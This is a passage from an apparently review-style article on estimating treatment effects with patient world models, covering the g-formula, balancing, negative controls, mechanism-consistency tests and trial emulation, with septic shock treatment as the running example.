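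Feng and colleagues call this treatment-confounder feedback. Blood pressure after the fluid is both a result of the first treatment and a reason for the second, norepinephrine, so ordinary adjustment fails whether or not it includes the pressure. Ignoring the pressure makes norepinephrine look deadly, while comparing fluid with no fluid among patients with the same later pressure leaves out any benefit the fluid had by raising it.

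The g-formula deals with both problems. For a patient in state l₀ who gets treatment a₀ and then a₁, it is

E[Y(a₀, a₁)] = Σ E[Y | l₀, a₀, l₁, a₁] × P(l₁ | l₀, a₀),

where Y is the outcome and the sum runs over every condition l₁ the patient might be in at the second decision. This is the calculation that gave 22%. A longer strategy adds one factor of the form P(lₜ | everything before t) for each step. The misleading figures of 12% and 27% come from putting P(l₁ | l₀, a₀, a₁) in place of P(l₁ | l₀, a₀), which lets the later treatment serve as a clue to the earlier blood pressure.

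### When a rollout computes the g-formula

A patient world model's transition model already supplies the factor that the g-formula needs. *TWICE* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that writing a treatment into the record and sampling forward is a form of g-computation, the usual name for estimating the g-formula by simulation. In the procedure Li and colleagues describe, the software applies the strategy to the patient's history to get the first treatment, draws the next set of measurements at random from the model's prediction, applies the strategy to those, and continues to the end. It repeats the simulation many times and averages the outcomes.

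Drawing the patient's next state at random, rather than using the expected state, can change which treatments are simulated. Suppose that after fluid the man has a 60% chance of a pressure of 75 mmHg and a 40% chance of 57.5, which gives an expected value of 68. A model that returns only the expected state, as Clin-JEPA does, would never trigger a rule to add norepinephrine below 65, so its user would unknowingly be simulating fluid alone.

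The strategy also has to set the treatments. Many patient models generate prescriptions along with everything else, which adds a factor, P(aₜ | history), for the hospital's prescribing habits and produces a forecast under usual care. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained such a model on records from the University of Tokyo Hospital and applied it to 195 COVID-19 admissions. They raised the patients' C-reactive protein, a blood marker of inflammation, by 50 to 200 mg/L and simulated the next seven days 256 times for each patient. Simulated deaths and prescriptions of the antiviral remdesivir both increased. When they raised creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, remdesivir prescriptions fell, as the guidance at the time would suggest.

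The experiment shows that the model learned how Tokyo's doctors prescribe, which could be useful for tasks such as planning drug stocks. Akagi and colleagues present it as evidence that the model can serve as a counterfactual simulator, but the simulated deaths at higher C-reactive protein include the effect of the extra remdesivir, and the experiment never compares patients with and without the drug. The expected results they checked against were also mostly known associations, which a model can reproduce without distinguishing causes from their markers.

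### Simulating, weighting and balancing

Researchers have tried three main ways of adjusting for confounders that change over time. G-Net, the model that Li and colleagues built, does g-computation with recurrent neural networks, which process a record step by step. It predicts each measurement and adds a random error drawn from its prediction errors on held-out patients. Its advantage for the septic shock question is that it can simulate a strategy that responds to the patient's condition, such as the fluid-first strategy in the target trial. But it has to predict every measurement that could influence treatment, at every step. With 25 vital signs and a forecast six steps ahead, it has to model the joint distribution of at least 130 numbers.

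The weighting method instead models how doctors choose treatments, and weights each patient by 1 / P(treatment received | history). In the 1,000-patient example, treated severe patients get a weight of 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 and treated mild patients get 1 / 0.2 = 5. The 168 deaths among the treated become 160 × 1.25 + 8 × 5 = 240 in a weighted population of 1,000, which gives the correct death rate of 24%. Over several steps the weights multiply, so a patient who received a treatment with a probability of one in five at each of five steps would count as 3,125 people. Li and colleagues add that the recurrent marginal structural network, the neural version of this method available at the time, could handle only treatment schedules fixed in advance.

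Balanced representations are meant to remove the link between the patient's state and the treatment. *Estimating Counterfactual Treatment Outcomes over Time Through Adversarially Balanced Representations* (2020) introduced the counterfactual recurrent network, which trains its encoder against a classifier that predicts the treatment from the latent state. The encoder has to make the classifier fail while still helping another part of the network predict the outcome. *Causal Transformer for Estimating Counterfactual Outcomes* (2022) uses a similar method with a transformer, and its theoretical section states that balancing "removes the bias induced by time-varying confounders".

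That claim has not held up well. In the 1,000-patient example, only severity predicts who gets the drug, so a latent state that does not predict treatment cannot contain information about severity. Without that information, the model again gives 33.6% against 18%. *Bounds on Representation-Induced Confounding Bias for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Melnychuk, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) shows that the problem extends to any compressed representation that discards information about confounders, and proposes a way to bound the resulting bias. The paper addresses a single treatment decision, but the same concern applies to the latent states of patient world models.

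*Model-agnostic meta-learners for estimating heterogeneous treatment effects over time* (2024) adds that the theoretical guarantees for balancing cover only treatments at a single time. They also require that the full history can be recovered from the representation, which is unrealistic for a long medical record. *IGC-Net for conditional average potential outcome estimation over time* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2024) argues that balancing was meant to reduce random error in small samples, not to correct for confounding. In its analysis, both balanced models estimate the outcome given the recorded sequence of treatments, the calculation that gave 12% and 27% above, and more data cannot remove the resulting error.

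*An Empirical Examination of Balancing Strategy for Counterfactual Estimation on Time Series* (Huang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without balancing. The tests used a tumour simulator in which the true outcome of every treatment is known and a parameter γ sets how strongly the patient's condition influences treatment. At γ of 1 and 3, the models did about as well without balancing. At 10, they mostly did better without it, and the results of the balanced versions varied more from run to run.

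But a method that targets the right quantity won't necessarily estimate it better. Hess and colleagues compared the methods with their own, IGC-Net, on the tumour simulator and on outcomes simulated from real intensive care records. The table gives the root-mean-square error, so lower is better. The intensive care columns are for models trained on 1,000 patients.

| Method | Adjustment | Tumour, γ = 10 | Tumour, γ = 20 | Intensive care, 2 steps | Intensive care, 6 steps |
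|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual recurrent network | Balancing | 4.05 | 4.80 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| Causal Transformer | Balancing | 3.44 | 4.49 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Recurrent marginal structural network | Weighting | 3.34 | 4.62 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| G-Net | g-computation by simulation | 3.51 | 4.24 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| IGC-Net | g-computation by regression | 3.13 | 3.71 | 0.30 | 0.54 |

On the intensive care data, Causal Transformer had much lower error than G-Net, even though G-Net was estimating the right quantity. Predicting 25 vital signs several steps ahead seems to have added more error to G-Net's predictions than confounding added to Causal Transformer's. Tripling the training data to 3,000 patients did not help G-Net either, and its six-step error was 1.11.

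IGC-Net avoids predicting all those measurements by working backwards. It first learns to predict the outcome from the history up to the last decision. It then uses its own prediction under the chosen treatment as the outcome to predict from the history one step earlier, and so on back to the present. In the fluid example, it would learn the death rates of 10% and 40% and then average them to 22%. It does best in every column, but Hess and colleagues designed it and tested it on simulated outcomes with no hidden confounders. It also has to be trained separately for each sequence of treatments, and it returns only an expected outcome, so a doctor would have no simulated course to look at.

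### Refusing to simulate

None of these methods can make up for a lack of similar patients who received the treatment. *CaMeWM* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2026) checks for this problem before it simulates a treatment. It predicts how liver tumours will look on CT after chemoembolisation, in which doctors deliver chemotherapy through the tumour's artery and block the vessel. It chooses between two versions of the procedure, one of which uses drug-loaded beads. For each version, it first estimates from the patient's scan and eight clinical variables how likely doctors were to choose that version for such a patient. If the probability is below 0.05, CaMeWM does not simulate that version. Otherwise it generates eight possible follow-up scans and converts each into expected survival over 36 months. It then ranks the options by expected survival, with a deduction for disagreement among the eight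 predictions.

A bedside tool for septic shock should have a check like this, but the real data barely tested it. CaMeWM did not abstain for any of the 79 patients, because doctors had used both versions on all kinds of patients. Gao and colleagues did not recalibrate the estimated probabilities, which came from models trained on at most about 63 patients each. In a group that size, a probability of 0.05 corresponds to about three people. The check also uses only recorded variables, so it cannot detect that doctors always avoided one version in patients with some unrecorded problem.

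Developers should report how much support there is even when the model does not abstain. Feng and colleagues recommend publishing the distribution of treatment probabilities and the effective sample size, which is

(Σw)² / Σw²

for patients with weights w. For the 500 treated patients in the first example, it is 1,000² / 3,125 = 320, so uneven prescribing has cost the analysis more than a third of its patients. CaMeWM's recommendations had an effective sample size of 37.4 out of 79. That is close to the maximum, since only about 40 patients had received the version it recommended, and the largest weight was a modest 2.66. Gao and colleagues estimated that following the recommendations would add 9.6 weeks of survival, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 18.1. They acknowledge that a confounder missing from the records would invalidate the result however realistic the scans.

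A rollout requires these figures at every hour, because a single average can hide the point at which the simulation runs out of similar patients.

### Switching the treatment off

A model can forecast accurately and still give absurd answers outside its data. *A Patient World Model for Early Forecasting of Digital Health Campaign Outcomes* (Wang, 2026) models how 147,173 people responded to online advertising for a heart drug. The model keeps a latent state for each person, updates it weekly with the advertisements they saw, and predicts whether they will see a relevant specialist or get a first prescription. Given four weeks of history and the advertisements people went on to see, it forecast 691 further prescriptions by the end of the year, compared with an actual total of 711.

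Wang then used the model to simulate specialist visits. With advertising at its recorded level, the model predicted that 31% of people would convert. Cutting advertising to a quarter of that level barely changed the prediction, and quadrupling it added 0.6 percentage points. Removing all advertising raised the prediction to 89%.

The model made this mistake because people in the records stopped seeing advertisements once they had converted, so it had learned that a week without advertisements was a strong sign of imminent conversion. A conventional machine-learning model given the same task made the same mistake, with a rise from 31% to 63%.

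Intensive care records have a similar pattern. Infusions stop when patients recover, move to a ward or die, so a simulated patient with every drug switched off may resemble someone about to leave the unit. This test would be worth running on any patient world model. In Wang's results, the dose-response curve looked reasonable at every dose above zero, so a smooth curve is weak reassurance.

### Negative controls and hidden confounders

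A negative control is a comparison in which the true effect is known to be zero, so any effect the model predicts must be an error. Lyu and colleagues mention that the predictions of an earlier model, FlatASCEND, moved in the expected direction for six of ten drugs, but the model failed its negative control, which casts doubt on those six results.

Passing a placebo test is less informative than failing one. Wang's model passed, with a change of less than 0.0001 in predicted conversion, and still produced the 89%. Lyu and colleagues had similarly mixed results with TWICE, which they trained on the intensive care records of 127,332 patients in Massachusetts. Adding an inert drug to the record barely changed the forecasts, and the model reproduced known side effects. They then tried a treatment that should have the opposite effect on a measurement. For the measurements that doctors were trying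 to correct, this treatment moved the forecast in the same direction as the right one.

Confounding by indication would explain all three results. Doctors do not prescribe a drug for its side effects, and whether a patient receives an inert drug is only weakly related to how sick they are. But doctors start norepinephrine because the patient's blood pressure is low and not recovering, so a model may learn to predict low pressure after any drug that acts on the circulation.

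A better negative control would be something doctors do for the same sick patients but which hardly affects survival. An arterial line, which measures blood pressure continuously, is a reasonable candidate. If adding one to the man's record makes his simulated death more likely, the model has probably learned that sicker patients tend to get arterial lines, and its forecasts for norepinephrine are suspect too.

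Controls can reveal confounding but cannot show that none remains. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to change the conclusion. Take the severe patients in the first example, of whom 40% died with the drug and 50% without it. Suppose that doctors tended to withhold the drug from frail patients and nobody charted frailty, so that 10% of the treated patients were frail and 35% of the untreated. Suppose also that the drug does nothing, and that 76% of frail patients and 36% of the others die whatever they get. Mortality would then be

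- with the drug: 0.10 × 76% + 0.90 × 36% = 40%
- without the drug: 0.35 × 76% + 0.65 × 36% = 50%

These are the observed figures, so frailty could account for the whole benefit. The apparent effect is the difference in frailty between the groups (25 percentage points) multiplied by frailty's effect on mortality (40 points). Developers can ask intensive care doctors whether those two numbers are plausible. Here, explaining the whole benefit would require a large imbalance in a powerful risk factor. If two rollouts differed by only two points, a 10-point imbalance in something that raised mortality by 20 points would explain the difference, and few doctors would rule that out.

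### Who would be harmed by a switch

Even a perfect trial cannot determine what fraction of patients a switch in treatment would harm, as the earlier comparison of more fluid with early norepinephrine showed. Qi and Xiong (2026) study this fraction in *Same Predictions, Different Harms*, defining it as the proportion of patients who would have a bad outcome under treatment A but not under treatment B.

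In the simplest example, patients first receive treatment A or B, which leads to one of three intermediate states, and then everyone gets the same care. Under either treatment, each state is equally likely and half the patients in it die, so overall mortality is 50% with both. Two different mechanisms fit these numbers.

One possibility is that half the patients would die in any of the three states and the other half would survive in any of them. The choice of treatment then makes no difference to anyone, and the fraction harmed by A is 0.

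Alternatively, switching treatment moves every patient from state 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, or from 3 to 1. Each patient would die in one or two of the states, and the six possible patterns are equally common. Among 18 patients, one for each combination of starting state and pattern, six die only under A, six die only under B, three die under both and three survive both. Nine still die under each treatment, but A has harmed a third of the patients.

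The two mechanisms produce identical tables of states and outcomes, so neither a trial nor any test of predictive accuracy can tell them apart. Simulating each patient under both treatments with the same random numbers and counting those who die under only one wouldn't settle the question either, because the count would depend on how the programmers used the random number generator. Qi and Xiong warn that sharing random numbers is itself a causal assumption.

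What the data can provide is a range. From overall mortality alone, the fraction harmed in this example could be anything from 0 to 1/2. Knowing the intermediate states lowers the maximum to 1/3, but only if the first treatment affects survival solely through the state and nothing else links the two stages. Qi and Xiong let users relax both conditions. If δ is the largest share of patients who, in the same state, would respond differently depending on their first treatment, and ρ measures the remaining dependence between the stages, the maximum is

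min{1/2, 1/3 + (ρ + δ)/2}.

With both at 0.05, it rises to 38%. When the two add up to 1/3, knowing the states no longer helps. Users have to choose both numbers, because observational data generally cannot reveal either. When Qi and Xiong applied their method to two public simulators, one of them for sepsis, the range it found was no narrower than a simpler calculation would have given.

For most treatment decisions, the average effect is enough. In the earlier comparison with more fluid, early norepinephrine might harm anywhere from none to 25 of every 100 patients, but five fewer die regardless. A doctor who knows nothing more about the man and wants to give him the best chance of surviving should therefore choose norepinephrine.

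The fraction matters if a death caused by changing treatment counts for more than a death prevented by it. Many people hold some version of this view, particularly when the new treatment would replace an established one. Suppose a hospital gives deaths caused by the change 20% more weight. In the worst case, norepinephrine saves 30 patients and kills 25, so the weighted benefit is 30 − 1.2 × 25 = 0. A hospital that reasons this way should ask for the whole range rather than a single number from a simulator.

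The fraction also affects what researchers should do next. If norepinephrine saves five patients and harms none, they would gain little from working out who should not have it. But if it saves 30 and kills 25, a test that could tell the two groups apart would bring mortality close to zero.

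## Testing whether simulated treatment effects are right

When developers test a forecast on stored records, they compare it with what happened under the treatment the patient received. The records contain no outcome for the other treatment, so a wrong prediction about it does not lower the model's score.

Suppose that the doctors in a database always set the norepinephrine rate d, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, from the current mean arterial pressure p, using the rule d = (75 − p) / 100. Two models have learned to predict the pressure an hour later:

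- model A: p + 40d
- model B: 60 + 0.2p − 40d

For a patient at 60 mmHg, the rule gives a rate of 0.15 and both models predict a pressure of 66. For a patient at 70, it gives 0.05 and both predict 72. The models agree on every patient in the records, so they have the same forecast error. But if a user doubles the first patient's rate to 0.30, model A predicts 72 and model B predicts 60.

Real prescribing is less regular than this, and records in which doctors treat similar patients differently can be used to tell the two models apart. This is reliable only if the exchangeability assumption holds.

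### Realistic images and agreement with doctors

Realistic output is no better than accurate prediction as evidence that a simulated treatment effect is right. Yang, Wang and colleagues describe MeWM, a model that simulates how liver tumours respond to treatment, in a 2025 conference paper. The paper is also titled *Medical World Model* but is separate from the perspective article. They used 338 pairs of CT scans from one centre, taken before and after chemoembolisation, and kept a tenth of them for testing. They also used 78 public cases from a cancer centre in Texas, but most went into fine-tuning, leaving about 16 for testing.

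Three radiologists each looked at 24 real scans of treated tumours and 24 generated by MeWM. They mistook five, seven and six of the generated scans for real ones. No radiologist mistook more than four of 24 scans from any of the four other generators, so MeWM's images were the most realistic. But a scan can look like a treated tumour without showing what a particular drug would do to a particular tumour. Fan and colleagues warn that better generative models make it easier to produce simulated futures that look plausible but are clinically wrong.

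Two further tests were more relevant to treatment. The component that turns scans into a risk score had a concordance index of 0.752, meaning it correctly ordered about three-quarters of comparable patient pairs by survival. This shows that the scans carry information about prognosis, but it doesn't show that changing the drug would lengthen anyone's life. The developers also compared MeWM's choice of drugs and blocking materials with the recorded treatment. Its F1 score was 52% on in-house data and 64% on the public cases. When doctors saw MeWM's suggestions, their own score on the in-house data rose from 49% to 62%. This means their choices moved closer to those of other doctors, which may or may not have been better for the patients.

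To test whether MeWM predicts a treatment effect correctly, the developers would have had to compare the survival of similar patients who received different drugs, and then check the model's predicted difference against the observed one.

### Mechanism consistency

For some treatments, the direction of the effect is already known. Norepinephrine raises blood pressure, so if a user raises only the norepinephrine rate, the predicted pressure should go up. *On the Divergence of Accuracy and Mechanism Consistency* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses such relationships, which it calls mechanisms, to test models on real records. Mechanism consistency is how often the forecast moves in the known direction.

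For a patient with history h, a recorded treatment plan a and an altered plan a′, the predicted effect on a measurement is the average change over the H steps of the forecast f:

Δ = (1/H) Σₖ [f(h, a′)ₖ − f(h, a)ₖ].

Mechanism consistency is then

MC = P(sign Δ = sign(δ) × s),

where s is +1 if raising the treatment should raise the measurement and −1 if it should lower it. The size and direction of the change to the plan is δ. Zhang and colleagues set it to +0.1 or −0.1, which moves the dose up or down by ten percentile points of the doses in the test data. The percentiles include the hours without the drug, so for a patient who is not on norepinephrine an upward shift can mean starting it.

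Suppose a test raises the planned norepinephrine rate in 200 stretches of the records, and the pressure forecast visibly changes in 180 of them. If the forecast rises, as it should, in 27 of those 180, mechanism consistency is 27 / 180 = 0.15. Guessing would give 0.5. The calculation leaves out the 20 cases where the forecast hardly moved, so a model that ignores norepinephrine altogether gets no score rather than a bad one. Developers should therefore also publish the number of excluded cases.

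### Accurate models that get the direction wrong

Zhang and colleagues assembled eight public datasets in which someone was controlling a system. Four come from engineering: a greenhouse, heating and cooling in buildings, district heating, and a wastewater plant. The four medical datasets cover anaesthesia during 3,443 operations, the intensive care of 8,478 patients from MIMIC-IV, and two groups of people wearing glucose sensors. The researchers varied whether the model predicts in a latent space or predicts the measurements directly, where the treatment plan enters the network, and whether the model carries a memory of earlier treatment. They trained every version with seven forecasting architectures and five random starts.

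The researchers fixed the list of mechanisms before training. The final list has 21 mechanisms across five of the datasets. A percentile shift does not apply to the glucose data, which record treatments only as single events, such as meals and injections. The researchers dropped the wastewater plant's only mechanism after seeing its scores, which were the lowest of all. They dropped it because the chemical takes longer to work than the 32 minutes the forecast covers, but they still report its scores.

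The most accurate design predicted in the latent space of a frozen autoencoder (a network trained beforehand to compress and reconstruct the measurements) and introduced the treatments at the output. Its mechanism consistency was 0.98 for district heating, 0.49 for buildings, 0.47 for the greenhouse, 0.41 for intensive care and 0.36 for anaesthesia, which is at or below chance on all but district heating. The less accurate designs also did poorly, averaging between 0.46 and 0.59 over the five datasets. District heating was the easy case because opening a valve directly increases the flow, and the recorded data already show the same relationship.

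In the intensive care data, when Zhang and colleagues raised the norepinephrine rate, the most accurate design predicted a fall in mean pressure in 85% of the cases that counted. They suggest this is probably because doctors give vasopressors when pressure is low. The exceptions, dobutamine and dopamine, fit this explanation. Both should speed up the heart, and the same design got the direction right in 86% and almost 100% of cases, respectively. Doctors mostly give these drugs to support the circulation, and a faster heart rate is largely a side effect. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in TWICE.

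The anaesthesia scores are harder to interpret because the forecast covered only 32 seconds (16 steps of two seconds each), and a change in a propofol infusion takes longer than that to have most of its effect. The wastewater plant was ruled out for the same reason. The intensive care forecasts do not have this problem, because they covered eight hours and norepinephrine acts within minutes.

Forecast error could hardly have revealed the problem, because most of the model's accuracy came from the patient's history. Hiding every future treatment from the model raised its average error on the intensive care data by only about 12%.

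### Training the model to respond in the right direction

Zhang and colleagues then added a penalty to the training, which they call directional supervision. For each patient history, the software makes one forecast with the recorded treatment and another with a single treatment raised by between 5 and 30 percentile points. The training minimises

L = L(forecast) + 0.1 × L(direction),

where L(forecast) is the usual prediction error and L(direction) is roughly the share of the response that goes the wrong way. The penalty covered 12 of the 21 mechanisms, and the researchers held out the other nine. The table gives the results for the medical ones when the treatment was raised.

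| Treatment raised | Correct response | In the penalty? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norepinephrine | Higher systolic pressure | Yes | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Norepinephrine | Higher mean pressure | Yes | 0.15 | 1.00 |
| Dobutamine | Faster heart rate | Yes | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Inspired oxygen | Higher oxygen saturation | Yes | 0.19 | 1.00 |
| Propofol | Deeper anaesthesia | Yes | 0.22 | 1.00 |
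| Propofol | Lower mean pressure | Yes | 0.57 | 1.00 |
| Phenylephrine | Higher systolic pressure | No | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Phenylephrine | Higher mean pressure | No | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Vasopressin | Higher mean pressure | No | 0.53 | 0.18 |
| Dopamine | Faster heart rate | No | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Remifentanil | Slower heart rate | No | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Remifentanil | Lower mean pressure | No | 0.28 | 0.16 |

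Every mechanism in the penalty reached a score of about 1.00, including when the researchers lowered the treatment, which they had never done in training. The model's response to norepinephrine had reversed, yet the median change in forecast error was only −0.05%, which directly shows that forecast error does not measure the response to treatment.

The held-out mechanisms did not improve in the same way. Phenylephrine is a vasopressor like norepinephrine, yet its scores barely changed. Vasopressin's score fell from about chance to 0.18. A doctor who used this model to compare the two drugs norepinephrine and vasopressin would usually see norepinephrine raising blood pressure and vasopressin lowering it, although both raise it. Correcting the simulated effects of some drugs and not others could therefore make comparisons between them worse.

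### What a correct sign does not test

The score counts a predicted rise of 1 mmHg the same as a rise of 30, but the doctor of the man in septic shock needs to know whether norepinephrine will bring his mean pressure above 65. The score can also miss timing errors because it averages over the whole forecast. A model that predicts the pressure will start to rise six hours after the infusion could still get a perfect score.

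The effects of many treatments also depend on the patient's condition. The building data contain a simple version of this problem. Raising the setpoint should raise the indoor temperature when the heat pump is heating and lower it when the pump is cooling. Only 21 of 506 trained models got both directions right. When Zhang and colleagues included the heating rule in the penalty, the score for cooling fell from 0.37 to 0.

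Fluid poses a similar problem in septic shock because it mainly helps patients who are short of it. Zhang and colleagues included fluid among the treatments but declared no mechanism for it, so their test can inform a choice between fluid and norepinephrine only on the norepinephrine side. The test also covers only vital signs, and they state that getting the direction of a response right does not establish its size or safety.

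A rule used to train a model also can't serve as an independent test of it. After directional supervision, the score of 1.00 for norepinephrine shows that the training worked, but a model trained on a mistaken rule would score just as well. The same applies to an intensive care model, discussed later, that has the signs of treatment effects built into it. Developers who use such rules should choose in advance some drugs to leave out of training and report the scores for those drugs separately. Zhang and colleagues split the mechanisms between training and testing almost entirely by treatment, so that training on norepinephrine's effect on systolic pressure could not help the model predict its effect on mean pressure.

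### Simulators in which the true effect is known

Testing the size of an effect requires a correct answer to compare it with, and researchers have not agreed on how to get one. Akagi and colleagues left treatment choices out of their simulations partly because there was no widely accepted way to evaluate them.

One approach is to test the model on simulated patients. *Learning Continuous Patient Trajectories from Electronic Health Records* (2026) used Synthea, a program that generates artificial medical records, to create 20,000 living patients aged 40 to 90, once under the program's normal rules and once without any prescriptions for high blood pressure. Among the 19,618 patients who could be compared, treatment lowered the last systolic reading within five years by an average of 20.48 mmHg. A model trained on these records should estimate the same average effect.

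The test is easier than it looks because neither of its two versions contains confounding by indication. In one version, every patient appears both with and without treatment, which never happens in a hospital. In the other, each patient appears once, and a scrambled version of the patient's identification number determines whether they appear with or without treatment, which makes the assignment effectively random. A model could therefore pass both versions and still predict the effect of norepinephrine in the wrong direction.

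Other benchmarks use real patient data and simulate only the treatments and outcomes. *A Foundation Model for Policy In-Context Longitudinal Causal Effect Estimation* (2026) describes one, adapted from the work of Hess and colleagues, that uses 25 vital signs from intensive care records. The simulated outcome is the sum of a smooth curve over time, a randomly chosen function of the vital signs, and noise. Vital signs and earlier outcomes influence which treatments a patient gets, and the researchers set how strongly. They also set each treatment's maximum effect and how long that effect lasts.

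The simulated data include confounding, but the model's input contains every variable that causes it. The simulator omits other influences on real treatment decisions, such as a family's request not to escalate care. Good results therefore show that a method works if its assumptions hold. Developers can make the test more demanding by removing a variable that drives treatment from the model's input and measuring how much the error grows.

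The invented outcome can also favour one method over another. In *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates* (2026), the researchers used data from 3,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-IV and calculated the outcome from the patients' measurements and treatments with a fixed formula. Because they chose the formula themselves, they repeated the tests with other outcome thresholds and with different groups of measurements determining the outcome. This is sensible because nobody knows the real formula for death from septic shock.

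The choice of test patients matters too. *CAETC* (2026) uses two groups. In the first, treatment depended on the patient's condition, as it ordinarily does, and was then random for five steps. In the second, treatment never depended on the patient's condition. Outcomes in the second group are harder to predict because even the histories differ from the training data. The first group is closer to clinical practice, where a doctor considers a different next step for a patient who has received the usual care.

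### Reproducing completed trials

Randomised trials provide true effects in real patients, at least on average. Comparing conventional analyses of records with trial results helps set expectations for how closely a patient world model should match the trials.

In *Emulation of Randomized Clinical Trials With Nonrandomized Database Analyses*, Wang and Schneeweiss describe RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that emulated 32 drug trials using US insurance claims. The correlation between the emulated and actual effects was 0.82 overall and 0.93 for the 16 trials whose design the researchers could copy closely. But the project had selected trials that looked feasible to emulate from claims, as *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials* explains.

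A wider search found weaker agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* compares 106 emulations with their trials and reports a correlation of 0.58 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.69). For the 62 close emulations, the correlation was 0.83. Across all pairs, 79% had results that differed by no more than chance could explain, but only half fully agreed on statistical significance.

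The septic shock question would not count as a close emulation, because the definition excludes treatments that start in hospital, as norepinephrine always does. That rule comes from work on insurance claims, which do not record such treatments, whereas intensive care databases do. Starting treatment in hospital may therefore be less of a problem for a model trained on MIMIC-IV, but there is little evidence on this, since only two of the 106 pairs were from intensive care.

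These comparisons may also look better than they should because researchers carried out every emulation in the review after the trial's results had been published. The review cites an earlier analysis of 16 comparisons in which the observational study came first. Those studies overestimated the benefits considerably, with a ratio of 1.31 between the two sets of mortality results. However, they were not designed as emulations, which could also explain the overestimates.

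To run this test on the septic shock tool, developers could take patients who meet the entry criteria of ARISE FLUIDS, simulate both strategies and compare the results with the trial's. The two groups in the trial did equally well on days alive and out of hospital, so a model in which treatment had no effect would pass on that outcome. Fluid on the lungs would be a much harder test because the groups differed sharply on it. A good set of trials would include some treatments that helped, some that harmed and some that made no difference, and the developers would state in advance how closely the simulated results must match the real ones.

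### Hiding the drug

A simulator can predict trial results quite well while knowing nothing about the drug. It may have learned, for example, how many patients with ulcerative colitis usually improve on a placebo. Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, proposes a check for this. Koyun extracted 9,996 comparisons between treatment groups from 7,207 registered trials, and tested each system twice, once with the full description of the trial and once with everything that identified the treatment removed. The result is

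interventional skill = 1 − MSE(full) / MSE(blind),

where MSE is the mean squared error. A system that gains nothing from knowing the drug scores zero. The table shows results for 878 comparisons from trials that posted results in 2023 or later. "Error removed" is relative to predicting the average effect every time.

| System | Error removed, drug hidden | Error removed, drug shown | Interventional skill |
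|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical model trained on the trial registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 |

Only Claude Sonnet 5, a large language model, clearly did better when shown the drug. When Koyun swapped the two treatment groups in its input, the predicted effect changed sign in 86% of cases, as it should. The registry model did better without the drug information. All four systems still beat the simple average with the drug shown, so each would appear to predict treatment effects on an ordinary leaderboard.

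The scores understate the systems' ability, because the rest of the description often reveals the hidden drug. Claude Haiku 4.5 could guess the drug's class 45% of the time. However, the language models may have seen some of the trial results in training, which could inflate their scores. Koyun could test this only for Llama, using 217 comparisons from trials completed after its training data ended. Llama's skill on these comparisons was 0.01, but the interval, from −0.10 to 0.12, is too wide to tell us much about whether earlier scores were inflated.

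These systems predict averages for whole trials and do not simulate patients, but the same check would also work for a patient world model. Developers could train a second copy of the model without the treatment entries and measure how much less accurately it reproduces trial results. They would need pat
ients' records from the trials, and Koyun notes that no public benchmark links such records to posted results.

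### A trial kept out of training

Predicting the results of a trial that played no part in building the model is an even stronger test. *Simulating clinical interventions with a generative multimodal model of human physiology* (Lutsker, Sapir and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to this with HealthFormer, a model trained on data from 12,102 participants in the Human Phenotype Project, an Israeli study of mostly healthy people. The data include 667 kinds of measurement and record, from blood tests and sleep to diet and medication.

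The researchers first compared HealthFormer's predictions with 41 results from published trials. For each result, they created artificial patients matching the trial's published description of its participants, added the treatment to the artificial patients' histories and used the model to predict the change. The predicted direction was right in all 41 cases, and in 30 the predicted average fell within the trial's 95% confidence interval.

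The perfect score for direction is weaker evidence than it seems, because the effects described in the paper are all improvements, and always predicting improvement would have got them right too. The treatments are also mostly long-term ones, such as statins and exercise, which doctors do not adjust from hour to hour as they do norepinephrine. That probably makes the direction of their effects easier to learn.

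Several of the predicted effect sizes were far from the trial results. HealthFormer predicted that rosuvastatin would lower LDL cholesterol by 24.7% and atorvastatin by 25.1%, but the trial found 46% and 37%. It missed almost half the effect of the stronger drug and predicted nearly equal effects for the two, which would not help someone choose between them. A separate twelve-month simulation did rank five cholesterol treatments in order of their known strength. HealthFormer also underestimated the weight loss from high-dose semaglutide, at 8.3% instead of 14.9%, and overestimated the effect of ramipril on blood pressure, at 10.1% instead of 2.4%. Lutsker and colleagues attribute the underestimates mainly to their training data, in which few people had changes as large as those in the trials. The records also did not distinguish moderate from intensive statin treatment.

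The held-out trial, PNP3, was a six-month randomised study of personalised nutrition with 200 participants who wore glucose sensors. None of them was in the training data. HealthFormer received each participant's initial measurements, six months of glucose readings and food diaries, and any clinic results collected during the trial. It predicted how much ten measurements would change by the end of the trial.

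The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.78 for diastolic blood pressure, 0.63 for body mass index, 0.61 for fasting glucose and 0.49 for HbA1c, a measure of average blood glucose over recent months. HealthFormer's predictions had lower error than predicting no change on nine of the ten measurements. The exception was HDL cholesterol, for which the researchers had data from only 15 people.

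Most of these figures depend on information that a doctor would not have when choosing a diet. Across the six measurements with enough data, the average correlation was 0.64 with all the information included, but only 0.39 with the initial measurements alone. The second correlation is the relevant one for a treatment decision, and it corresponds to about 15% of the variation between participants.

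Even that correlation of 0.39 may have little to do with the diet. People whose blood pressure is unusually high on the first day tend to have a lower reading later whatever they eat, so a model can predict who will improve without any information about the treatment. Comparing HealthFormer with a prediction of no change does not rule this out. Koyun's check would help, because if the correlation stayed at 0.39 when the diet was hidden, the model would be predicting natural fluctuation. The trial was also not fully independent, since the research group that produced the training data ran it, using the same type of glucose sensor and food diary conventions.

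### From average effects to individual ones

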